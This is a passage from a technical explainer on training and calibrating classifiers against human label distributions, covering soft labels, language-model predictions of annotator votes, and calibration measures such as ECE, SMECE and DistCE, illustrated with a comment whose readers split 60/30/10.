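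A separate head for each annotator can help when disagreement comes from stable differences between people. If a platform later decides to give moderators more weight than ordinary users, it can reweight the heads without retraining. But the dataset must record who gave each label, which ChaosNLI doesn't, and each annotator must have labelled enough inputs to train a head.

| Method | What it trains on for the comment | What it requires |
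|---|---|---|
| Majority label | (1, 0, 0) | One label per input |
| Soft label | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Vote counts |
| Repeated annotations | Ten one-hot copies | Vote counts and more computation |
| One head per annotator | Each reader's label, on that reader's head | Annotator identities and many labels from each person |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | One label per input and a choice of α |
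| Distillation | The teacher's forecast | A teacher that has learned the right distributions |

### Results on images

CIFAR-10H drew wide interest to human soft labels for image classifiers. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of its images at a time, once with the human label distributions and once with the usual one-hot labels. They then tested them on the other 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and on several datasets increasingly unlike the training data.

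Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 images. On the most distant collection, in which "deer" included ibexes and gazelles and "horse" included zebras, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the one-hot labels improved much more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant collection. The networks trained on soft labels still made many mistakes, but with much less confidence.

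Any softening of the labels might have produced this, so Peterson and colleagues compared several alternatives. They took networks that had already learned CIFAR-10 and trained them further on different targets. These are the results for VGG, one of the older designs, as cross-entropy on held-out images:

| Further training on | Against human distributions | Against original labels |
|---|---|---|
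| One-hot labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Blended pairs of images and labels ("mixup") | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| One average distribution per class | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Each image's own distribution | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Labels sampled from each image's distribution | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Giving every cat image the average distribution for cats helped, and giving each image its own distribution helped considerably more. Sampled labels worked as well as full distributions, as their equal expected losses suggest. The right-hand column shows almost no difference, so the human distributions added little at this stage if the only goal is to predict the original CIFAR-10 labels.

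The accuracy results are also confounded, because having fifty people relabel an image may correct a wrong label as well as reveal an ambiguous one. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that earlier studies mixed the two effects. To separate them, they added a third condition in which networks trained on one-hot labels made from the new majority votes. The change in accuracy from the original labels to the new votes measures the benefit of relabelling, and the further change from the new votes to the full distributions measures the benefit of soft labels. The table shows LeNet's accuracy changes, in percentage points, on images that annotators disagreed about.

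| Images | Accuracy: relabelling | Accuracy: soft labels | KL: original labels | KL: new votes | KL: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −0.2 | +2.9 | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Blended digits | +4.4 | +4.4 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Soft labels modestly improved accuracy even after relabelling, and had a much larger effect on the KL divergence. On images where the annotators were unanimous, LeNet's KL divergence was almost the same with the new votes as with the soft labels (0.175 and 0.181 for handwritten digits).

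LeNet's confidence also tracked annotators' uncertainty more closely when it was trained on soft labels. On handwritten digits, its confidence had a correlation of −0.70 with the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" at least once, compared with −0.47 when it was trained on majority labels. These networks learned from about six annotations per image, far fewer than in CIFAR-10H. But they are very small by current standards, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming similar results for medical images or text.

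### Results on text

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares soft and majority labels on ChaosNLI, the politeness dataset POPQUORN (6.7 annotations per text), and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Only a small classifier was trained, using fixed embeddings from a large pretrained network.

| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Increase in entropy correlation |
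|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 40% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 119% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 24% |

The paper reports that soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 32% on average, but its own results show an average of about 20%, and 32% is the figure for the images alone. The average 61% increase in entropy correlation is correct but depends heavily on ChaosNLI, where the correlation rose from 0.130 to a still weak 0.284. Kohli reached 0.643 on the same dataset by training the whole language model, so the fixed inputs probably limited performance seriously.

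Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. The classifiers trained on majority labels also began to overfit earlier. Their validation loss started rising while the soft-label classifiers' loss was still falling.

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest test of training methods, using six datasets that cover hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, natural language inference, moral sentiment and requests for legal help. They scored each method on several measures, some against majority labels and others against the full distributions, which gave 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Soft labels beat majority labels in 68 combinations. Repeated annotations also beat majority labels in 68, though not the same 68. Separate heads for each annotator did worse than both methods on average.

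More elaborate methods generally did worse. One method, which trained only on the annotation with the lowest loss, performed worse than majority voting on ChaosNLI and the Arabic data. For the comment, that annotation is always "civil", the label the classifier already favours, so the other four votes have no effect.

Another method directly maximised the overlap between the forecast and the votes, Σₖ min(tₖ, qₖ). On one hate-speech dataset, a model trained this way never predicted hate speech, which Kurniawan and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the hateful class. Training on this measure also rewards overconfident forecasts when annotations are few. With one sampled label for the comment, the expected overlap is 0.6 for a forecast of (1, 0, 0) but only 0.46 for the correct forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

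Most of the exceptions for soft labels came from LLaMA on measures that use majority labels, or from the Arabic dataset, which has about a thousand texts, each labeled by three annotators. Results on that dataset also varied a lot between runs.

### When a majority vote costs accuracy

Cheng and colleagues' theory helps explain why training on label distributions improves calibration fairly consistently but accuracy so unevenly. Training on majority votes inflates the logits whether the inputs are easy or hard, so it always worsens calibration. How much it lowers accuracy depends on how many inputs are near an even split between labels.

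They describe this with a number β. The share of inputs whose probability lies within a small distance ε of one half shrinks like ε^β as ε gets smaller. When β is close to 0, a large share of inputs are nearly coin tosses, and when β is large, hardly any are. When m annotators vote on each input, the variance of the estimated decision boundary changes like m raised to the power −(2 − β)/2, which gives the 1/√m mentioned earlier when β = 1. With all the labels and a correct model, it falls like 1/m for every β. Going from 1 annotator per input to 100 then has roughly these effects:

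| β | Variance with all labels | Variance with majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 times smaller | Almost 100 times smaller |
| 1 | 100 times smaller | 10 times smaller |
| 2 | 100 times smaller | No change |
| 3 | 100 times smaller | 10 times larger |

Voting therefore does almost no harm on very noisy problems and the most harm on easy ones. On an easy problem, voting over many labels removes nearly every dissenting label, including the occasional ones near the boundary that show where it should go. Many different boundaries can then separate the two classes perfectly.

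Votes can still be the safer choice when the classifier uses the wrong formula for annotators' probabilities. Cheng and colleagues show that a project can avoid this problem by estimating the formula from the data and then refitting the classifier on every label. The same approach works with a good estimate of each annotator's reliability, so a project can give less weight to careless annotators without reducing the answers to a single label.

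They also compared several ways of combining labels on CIFAR-10 images with simulated annotators. Training on every label gave the lowest error, followed by soft labels from a Dawid–Skene model, that model's single best labels, and majority votes. This test favours using every label, because the simulated annotators followed the same kind of formula that the classifier assumed. On the real CIFAR-10H votes, the methods differed little over the whole dataset, since nearly all annotators agreed on most images. Using every label did better on the 441 images where at most 90% of annotators agreed on whether the image belonged to a given class.

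### Few annotations and overfitting

A soft label built from three votes can be as misleading as a majority label, since it is one-hot whenever the three readers happen to agree. A network that memorises its training set will reproduce these chance agreements, even if its loss uses the full distribution. Soft labels slow overfitting but don't prevent it, so it still makes sense to stop training when the loss on held-out inputs starts to rise. That loss should use the held-out vote fractions, because accuracy against majority labels can stay flat while the probabilities get worse.

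The clearest negative result comes from hate speech detection. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on about 42,000 posts with one to five annotations each. Soft labels gave slightly better ECE and Brier scores than majority labels, and predictions slightly closer to the vote distributions. The researchers then let the model abstain on the posts it was least confident about, which is one of the main practical uses of a confidence score. To reach 95% accuracy on the posts it answered, the model had to abstain on about 68% of posts when trained on soft labels, and 52% when trained on majority labels. At a target of 85% accuracy, the two abstention rates were almost equal.

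This is surprising, because with two classes and a fixed number of voters, a label's chance of winning the vote rises with its probability in π(x). A model that had learned π(x) perfectly should therefore identify which posts to skip. Khurana and colleagues think a few annotations per post are not enough to learn how a crowd would respond.

The way they built the soft labels may have made this worse. They applied the softmax to the vote counts, so three votes against two became (0.731, 0.269) instead of (0.6, 0.4). A single vote against none also becomes (0.731, 0.269), so a post that split five annotators three to two had the same target as a post that only one person had labeled.

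They got better results by training the main model on majority labels, training a separate small model to predict the crowd's distribution, and having the system abstain when the two predictions are far apart or the main model has low confidence. On 312 test pairs from ChaosNLI, where the small model could learn from 100 votes per pair, the share of pairs that the system could answer with 90% accuracy rose from 8% to 36%. They had no such data for hate speech, so they built the crowd from 24 people who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts in other datasets. On the original hate-speech test set, the method did no better overall than using the main model's own confidence, but it helped on three unfamiliar hate-speech datasets.

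## Using language models to predict label distributions

A large language model can label a comment without any training on that task. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A team that can't afford ten readers per comment might use a model to predict how ten readers would answer. The team can read the probabilities of the label tokens, sample many answers and count them, or prompt the model to state percentages. These methods can give very different distributions for the same comment.

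### Reading the probabilities of the label tokens

Suppose the prompt shows the comment and asks for one of the three labels. For the first token of its answer, the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "civil", 0.135 to "rude" and 0.045 to "threatening". The remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens, such as a line break or "The". Dividing the label probabilities by their sum of 0.9 gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). These are the probabilities that this model gives each label in response to this prompt, provided it gives one of the three. They may differ from the probabilities that a reader would choose each label.

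A label can also take up several tokens. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "SUPPORTS", which Llama models split into three. The label's probability is then the product of three conditional probabilities, and in rare cases the most likely first token doesn't begin the most likely label. Using single letters as labels avoids this. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that first-token probabilities don't describe the final answer if the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

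Even when computed correctly, a language model's label probabilities are often too extreme. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), most models' probabilities of answering "yes" were close to 0 or 1, unlike the human ratings of the same statements.

### Sampling many answers

Sampling a model's answer many times estimates the model's own answer distribution. This also works when the model reasons first or when the provider hides the token probabilities. But if the model gives "civil" a probability of 0.999, the chance that 100 samples are all "civil" is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the estimated distribution is (1, 0, 0), while 100 readers would split about 60/30/10, a total variation distance of 0.4.

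The 100 samples are more like 100 answers from one reader than one answer from each of 100 readers. If they are all identical, we can be 95% confident that the model's probability of giving any other answer is below about 3%, but we learn nothing about the 40 readers who would choose another label. The wording of the prompt also matters, because if we ask the model which label most readers would choose, "civil" is the right answer every time.

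*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) has a real example. Llama-3.3-70B had to name a destination for flights from one airport. In 300 separate requests it named only two destinations, but a single request for a full distribution produced 35. (A longer list isn't necessarily a more accurate one.)

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities and makes the answers more varied, for clear comments as well as contested ones. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled emotion labels for Reddit comments at four temperatures. For GPT-5.4-mini, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought the distributions slightly closer to the human ones, but the correlation between the entropy of the model's answers and that of the human labels barely changed, going from 0.216 to 0.209.

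Asking a language model to answer as different people may not add much variety. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted models with the profiles and writings of individual experts, and the answers varied relatively little across experts but far more across models from different providers.

### Asking for percentages

The prompt can instead ask how many of 100 readers would choose each label. A reply of "60, 30 and 10" predicts people's choices, so a model can give it even if it would choose the same label every time when labeling the text itself. But nothing ensures that these numbers match the model's token probabilities or the choices of actual readers, so they may be only a plausible guess.

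Still, the percentages a model states are often more accurate than its other outputs. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), the percentages that GPT-4 stated for the opinions of demographic groups had an average total variation distance of 0.204 from the real ones. The distance was 0.237 when GPT-4 wrote out a sequence of simulated answers, and 0.250 for people who tried to guess the percentages. People are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents believe, so doing better than them is weak evidence of accuracy.

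*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model to state percentages with sampling ten answers from it, in 120 settings that used data on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The stated percentages were closer to the annotators' vote fractions in 92.5% of the settings. However, the comparison exaggerates their advantage, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. Even a model that could predict the vote fractions perfectly would have given the same answer all ten times and scored badly.

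*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated distributions more accurate overall, this time compared with distributions sampled by having the model answer as an individual. The main exceptions were models trained on data about human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. Both methods are worth testing on a few hundred inputs with human votes before choosing one.

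### How close the predictions come to human votes

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task was a competition that compared predictions from 15 teams with simple baselines. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets, which cover irony in nine languages, natural language inference (the 500 pairs with explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected), sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6, and paraphrases on a scale from −5 to 5. The organisers scored irony and inference by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. For the two rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the probability has to move. Lower scores are better on both measures.

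| System | Irony | Inference | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.449 | 0.746 | 1.200 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.382 | 0.792 | 1.120 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.233 | 0.835 | 0.983 |
| Most frequent training distribution | 0.518 | 0.595 | 1.170 | 3.231 |
| Random prediction | 0.687 | 0.676 | 1.543 | 3.350 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, which came first and second overall, used large language models. The team twinhter trained a much smaller BERT-family model and did better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item.

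With two labels, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that Opt-ICL's probability of "ironic" was off by 0.21 on average, against 0.26 for the baseline. Part of the remaining error is noise that no system could predict, because most of the posts had only about five votes. If 70% of people would call a post ironic, even a forecast of exactly 0.7 would differ from the fraction among five voters by 0.17 on average.

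Models without any task-specific training do worse. Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models on 2,000 comments with 28 possible emotion labels. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.558 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.587 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.584 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.453 for Qwen3-8B. It was 0.299 for RoBERTa, a small network trained on the same collection of comments. Having only three to five human votes per comment, spread over 28 labels, raises all these figures, and RoBERTa may have seen some of the comments in training, but the gap is large. The models came closest to the human votes on emotions that people name explicitly, such as gratitude and love.

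The broadest comparison is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including ChaosNLI. Their score is

100 × (1 − distance from the model's forecast to the human distribution / distance from an even split to the human distribution)

where both distances are total variation. (They average the denominator over each dataset.) An even split over the comment's three labels is 0.267 away from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The forecast (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) therefore scores 25, and 100 identical samples score −50, which is worse than claiming complete ignorance. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 on average, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size and, across eight models, had a correlation of 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge. Current models are far stronger on such tests, so these figures probably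 understate what they can do.

### Preference tuning and reasoning training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions that people mostly agreed about, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. The benefit reached zero when the entropy of people's answers was about 0.8 of the maximum, and above that the tuned models did worse than the base models. The comment, at 0.82, is close to that point.

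Their explanation is that learning to predict text rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while preference tuning rewards it for concentrating on one highly rated answer. This is plausible, but they read token probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned models for percentages, so some of the difference may come from measuring them in different ways.

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained this way, with preference-tuned models from the same base models. On items that divided the annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the annotators' votes in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models' output was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines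 in the same way, while the preference-tuned models' output took account of readers with different backgrounds.

However, the minority share on the divided items was between a third and a half, so always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 0.17. The average error was larger than that in every setting, with and without reasoning training. A model can score well on such items by hedging, even if it can't tell which items are contested. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models were closer to the votes in 62% of comparisons. The 18% figure is therefore weaker evidence of harm from reasoning training than it appears.

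Ni and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before answering helped preference-tuned models. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on the three parts of ChaosNLI, comparing the token probabilities before and after the reasoning with the human votes. The divergence from the votes fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and part. For a Qwen model on the MNLI pairs, it fell from 0.093 to 0.080, even though accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%.

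They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. Most of the variation in divergence depended on which model answered. Reasoning seems to determine which label the model ranks first and to have much less influence on how it divides the rest of the probability. In SimBench, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

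### Adding a few human annotations or explanations

Examples of a particular annotator's labels help more than general examples do. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) predicts each annotator's answer separately, with as many of that person's earlier labels as possible in the prompt, and averages the predictions into a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these earlier labels produced large gains, while age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) also predicts individual annotators' labels first, using ten examples from each person. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results may not carry over to new people. When Ni and colleagues put five general examples in the prompt, predictions improved for hate speech and got worse for chatbot replies.

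Explanations can also replace some votes. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) gave two models the explanations that four annotators had written for their labels on ChaosNLI pairs, which brought the models' distributions closer to those of the 100 annotators. In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), explanations written by a model worked about as well as human ones, as long as a few human labels guided the selection. *EVADE* (2025) had models judge such explanations and discard the weak ones, which also brought the distributions closer to the human votes until the filter became too strict.

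These methods narrow the gap between the predicted distributions and the human votes but don't close it. *Seeing the Big through the Small* also found that distributions closer to the votes weren't reliably better for training another model. With thousands of annotated items, training a small network is still hard to beat. In the study by Ni and colleagues, such networks came closer to the votes than the best language model on four of the five sets of items that divided annotators.

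### Why calibration on factual questions doesn't carry over

Some language models are well calibrated on questions with one correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were right about 70% of the time when their confidence was 70%. A model that was right only 60% of the time at that confidence could lower its training loss by shifting probability away from its most likely answers, so ordinary training tends to remove the error. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and reasoning before the answer each broke this calibration.

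A model's confidence in a factual answer estimates the probability that the answer is correct, not the share of people who would give it. Suppose 40% of people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the right answer should still give "Canberra" a probability near 1, and copying the 40% would make it a worse source of facts. Conversely, a model may be unsure of a date on which all historians agree. An ambiguous comment has no correct answer, so this kind of confidence does not apply to it.

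A developer can instead train a model to state a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose its label. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for this in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, and its confidence moved closer to the annotators' share on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. With two labels, their reward for confidence equals the overlap measure that Kurniawan and colleagues tested, so it also favours overconfidence when votes are few. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but on whole stated distributions.

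### When model annotations can replace people in a calibration set

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the best case for replacing human annotators with language models. They had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies with the more reliable labels, the students' agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excluding one older model, the models' agreement with the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the students.

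Human-level agreement is not enough for calibration, though. A model that always answers "civil" on comments like the one with the 60/30/10 split agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, while two random readers agree only 46% of the time. The model looks better than a human annotator, but its labels contain none of the readers' disagreement. If a classifier were calibrated on these labels, a confidence of 1 in "civil" would look perfect. A conformal method designed to include the next reader's label 90% of the time could return "civil" alone and include that reader's label only 60% of the time. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) warns of the same problem in a related setting, where simply merging model-generated outcomes into the calibration data would generally break the coverage guarantee.

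Model labels can safely supplement human ones if a random sample has both. Suppose a model labels 20% of 10,000 comments as rude. On another 500 comments from the same source, it labels 25% as rude and human readers label 35% as rude. The corrected estimate of the share of rude comments is 20% + (35% − 25%) = 30%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, but the estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone only if the model's labels match the human ones closely enough, and otherwise the model's labels add noise.

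Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, use this correction to learn which inputs need wider prediction sets. They then set the final threshold on human-verified data not used in the learning step, so the overall coverage guarantee holds however bad the synthetic labels are. On seven of eight datasets with numerical outcomes, their main method made coverage more even across kinds of input. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) also uses synthetic data to set the threshold, with a procedure designed to keep a guarantee.

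Language models can help to choose which comments people should label, to pre-train a classifier or to make an estimate more precise, but the final calibration labels should come from people. A project could use model labels alone if they had the same distribution as human labels among inputs with the same forecast. Checking this requires human labels for a random sample of inputs, which could then serve as the calibration set. Labeling the sample need not be expensive, because with 1,000 comments and one reader each, the standard error of an overall frequency is at most 0.016.

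## Measuring calibration against label distributions

A classifier predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) for the comment, while the readers' label distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Some measures of this error compare averages over groups of inputs, as ECE does, and others compare the two distributions for each input. Two measures can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. To keep the formulas simple, we assume for now that we know π(x) exactly.

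### ECE with sampled labels

The smallest change to standard practice is to keep ECE but replace the voted labels with sampled ones. Tao and colleagues draw one label per input, calculate the ECE with 15 bins, and average the result over S = 100 draws:

sampled-label ECE = (1/S) Σₛ ECE(labels from draw s)

In a large set of comments like this one, 60% of the sampled labels are "civil" and the confidence is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.2. Tao and colleagues defend ECE against the argument that it doesn't suit such data. They say it captures the overconfidence a user experiences when one person's label decides whether the prediction was right.

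Averaging ECE over label draws doesn't remove all the noise. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across draws. With 100 comments and a correct forecast of 0.6, the average ECE is about 0.04, however many draws we take. With 10,000 comments, it is about 0.004.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, avoids this noise by not drawing labels at all. SMECE is for two classes. It sorts inputs into bins by the forecast probability of one class, say "civil", and compares the average forecast in each bin with the average soft label:

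SMECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |average forecast(Bₘ) − average soft label(Bₘ)|

For the comment, the gap is |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2. A forecast that equals the soft label on every input scores zero, even in a small dataset. Kohli uses a version for several classes, Dist-ECE, which averages the gap over the classes. For the comment, Dist-ECE is (0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.133.

Leznik's case against ECE is overstated, though. In the main simulation, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities has an ECE of 0.116, while an overconfident one has an ECE of 0.040. But the simulation labels every input with a probability above one half as positive, which amounts to a vote among infinitely many annotators. Leznik concedes that with sampled labels the perfect forecaster's ECE tends to zero as the dataset grows. (A later passage denies this, mistakenly. Among inputs with a probability of 0.7, 70% of the sampled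 labels are positive, so no gap remains.)

SMECE is therefore a less noisy version of ECE against sampled labels, and it has the same main weakness. On the platform where half the comments seem civil to everyone and the other half seem civil to one reader in five, a forecast of 0.6 for every comment has a SMECE of zero.

### Comparing the distributions input by input

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that don't need bins. The strictest is the distribution calibration error (DistCE), the total variation distance between the forecast and the label distribution. It is 0.2 for the comment. On the platform, the constant forecast of 0.6 has a DistCE of 0.4 on every comment, so DistCE detects the error that SMECE misses.

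The entropy calibration error compares how spread out the two distributions are:

EntCE(x) = H(q) − H(π)

For the comment, EntCE is 0.613 − 0.898 = −0.285 with natural logarithms. A negative value means the classifier is more certain than the readers. Positive and negative values can cancel across a dataset, so Baan and colleagues also average the absolute values. EntCE does not depend on which label gets which probability, so the forecast (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has an EntCE of zero even though it makes "threatening" the most likely label.

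The ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of inputs for which the classifier ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators. The comment counts as a match, but it would also match if the forecast were (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). Baan and colleagues leave open how to handle ties, which are common when few people label each input.

Entropy correlation, which Plank lists among the earlier measures, is useful alongside EntCE. If a classifier's entropy is always half the annotators' entropy, the correlation is 1 and only EntCE measures the overconfidence. Papers also often report the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With natural logarithms, the distance for the comment is 0.155. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of disagreement about text and images, reports this distance alongside total variation and accuracy against the majority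 label.

### Brier score and log loss against the soft target

Replacing the one-hot label in the Brier score with the label distribution gives the soft Brier score:

Σₖ (qₖ − πₖ)² = 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065

Papers also use "Brier score" for the average over sampled labels, which is 0.605 for the comment. This average exceeds the squared distance by 0.54, the score that the correct forecast gets on sampled labels. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that the squared distance is the expected penalty for forecasting something other than the true distribution. Log loss against the soft target is the cross-entropy, 1.003, and the corresponding penalty is the KL divergence, 0.105.

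Kohli splits the soft Brier score into three parts:

soft Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the average forecast and the average vote fraction in each bin. Resolution measures how much the average vote fractions differ between bins, and uncertainty measures how much the vote fractions vary over the whole dataset. On the platform, the uncertainty is 0.32. The constant forecast of 0.6 has reliability and resolution of 0, so its score is 0.32. Forecasting π(x) also gives a reliability of 0, but its resolution is 0.32, so its score is 0. Like reliability, ECE and SMECE measure only calibration error.

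Kang and Mussmann object that soft measures show how well distributions match, not how good the resulting decisions are. The forecasts (0.82, 0.13, 0.05) and (0.38, 0.46, 0.16) both have a total variation distance of 0.22 from the comment's label distribution. If the loss is 5 for leaving up a rude or threatening comment and 1 for a review, acting on the first forecast leaves the comment up, while acting on the second correctly sends it to review. Projects with known losses should also calculate the expected loss.

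### The ChaosNLI test

Baan and colleagues tested their measures on the 1,514 ChaosNLI pairs that come from SNLI. They trained RoBERTa on ordinary SNLI labels with three random seeds, then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number before the softmax. The oracle in the last column outputs the fraction of the 100 votes that each label received.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
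|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against voted labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against voted labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average absolute EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Its score of 0.25 means that, on average, a quarter of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Temperature scaling reduces RoBERTa's ECE by about 80% but its DistCE by only 15%.

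The distribution of errors across pairs helps explain the difference. After temperature scaling, fewer pairs had very large errors, but fewer also had errors close to zero. A single temperature flattens every forecast, including those for pairs on which nearly all annotators agree. The average EntCE rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the classifier went from being more certain than the annotators, on average, to less certain.

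Baan and colleagues chose the temperature of 2.0 because it gave the lowest ECE on the test pairs, so the ECE of 0.03 is a best case. A temperature fitted to the vote fractions might bring DistCE below 0.22.

### Does ordinary calibration capture disagreement?

Baan and colleagues were partly responding to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022). *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* argues that a well-calibrated classifier already captures human disagreement, in which case projects wouldn't need to pay for label distributions. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on SNLI and MNLI. They then either trained it further on about 36,000 pairs with five votes each or only applied temperature scaling. The table gives the ECE against voted labels and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance from the 100 votes for both parts of ChaosNLI.

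| Treatment | ECE, SNLI part | JS distance, SNLI part | ECE, MNLI part | JS distance, MNLI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.297 | 0.343 |
| Further training, one-hot labels | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.292 | 0.348 |
| Further training, smoothed labels | 0.029 | 0.233 | 0.018 | 0.255 |
| Further training, fractions of five votes | 0.051 | 0.192 | 0.204 | 0.276 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.024 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.233 |

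The results partly support them. Temperature scaling came close to the vote fractions on the SNLI part and beat them on the MNLI part, although its temperatures, 2.0 and 4.0, were again chosen on the test pairs. But a lower ECE didn't always go with a smaller distance. On the SNLI part, smoothing had a lower ECE than the vote fractions but a clearly larger distance.

Wang and colleagues say that a calibrated classifier's confidence reflects the judgements of many people, but their ECE counts only the majority label as correct. A classifier calibrated by this measure has an average confidence equal to its accuracy against the majority label. On the SNLI part, BERT's accuracy was 0.748, and the average share of annotators who chose the majority label was about 0.75 (one minus the oracle's ECE). Lowering BERT's average confidence from 0.88 to 0.76 brought it close to both values only because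 they happened to be nearly equal. A classifier with 95% accuracy against the majority label would need an average confidence of 0.95 to be calibrated, far above the average share of annotators who chose that label.

Later work suggests that ordinary calibration can match the overall amount of disagreement without identifying the contested inputs. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) found that flattening a classifier's forecasts until their entropy matched that of the annotators cut the KL divergence by almost half, but concluded that the classifier had not learned the label distributions. In Kohli's experiment, temperature scaling raised the entropy correlation of a classifier trained on majority labels only from 0.487 to 0.491, far below the 0.643 for training on vote fractions. ECE would have picked the wrong classifier:

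| Training target | ECE, voted labels | Dist-ECE | Soft Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| Fractions of 100 votes | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 |

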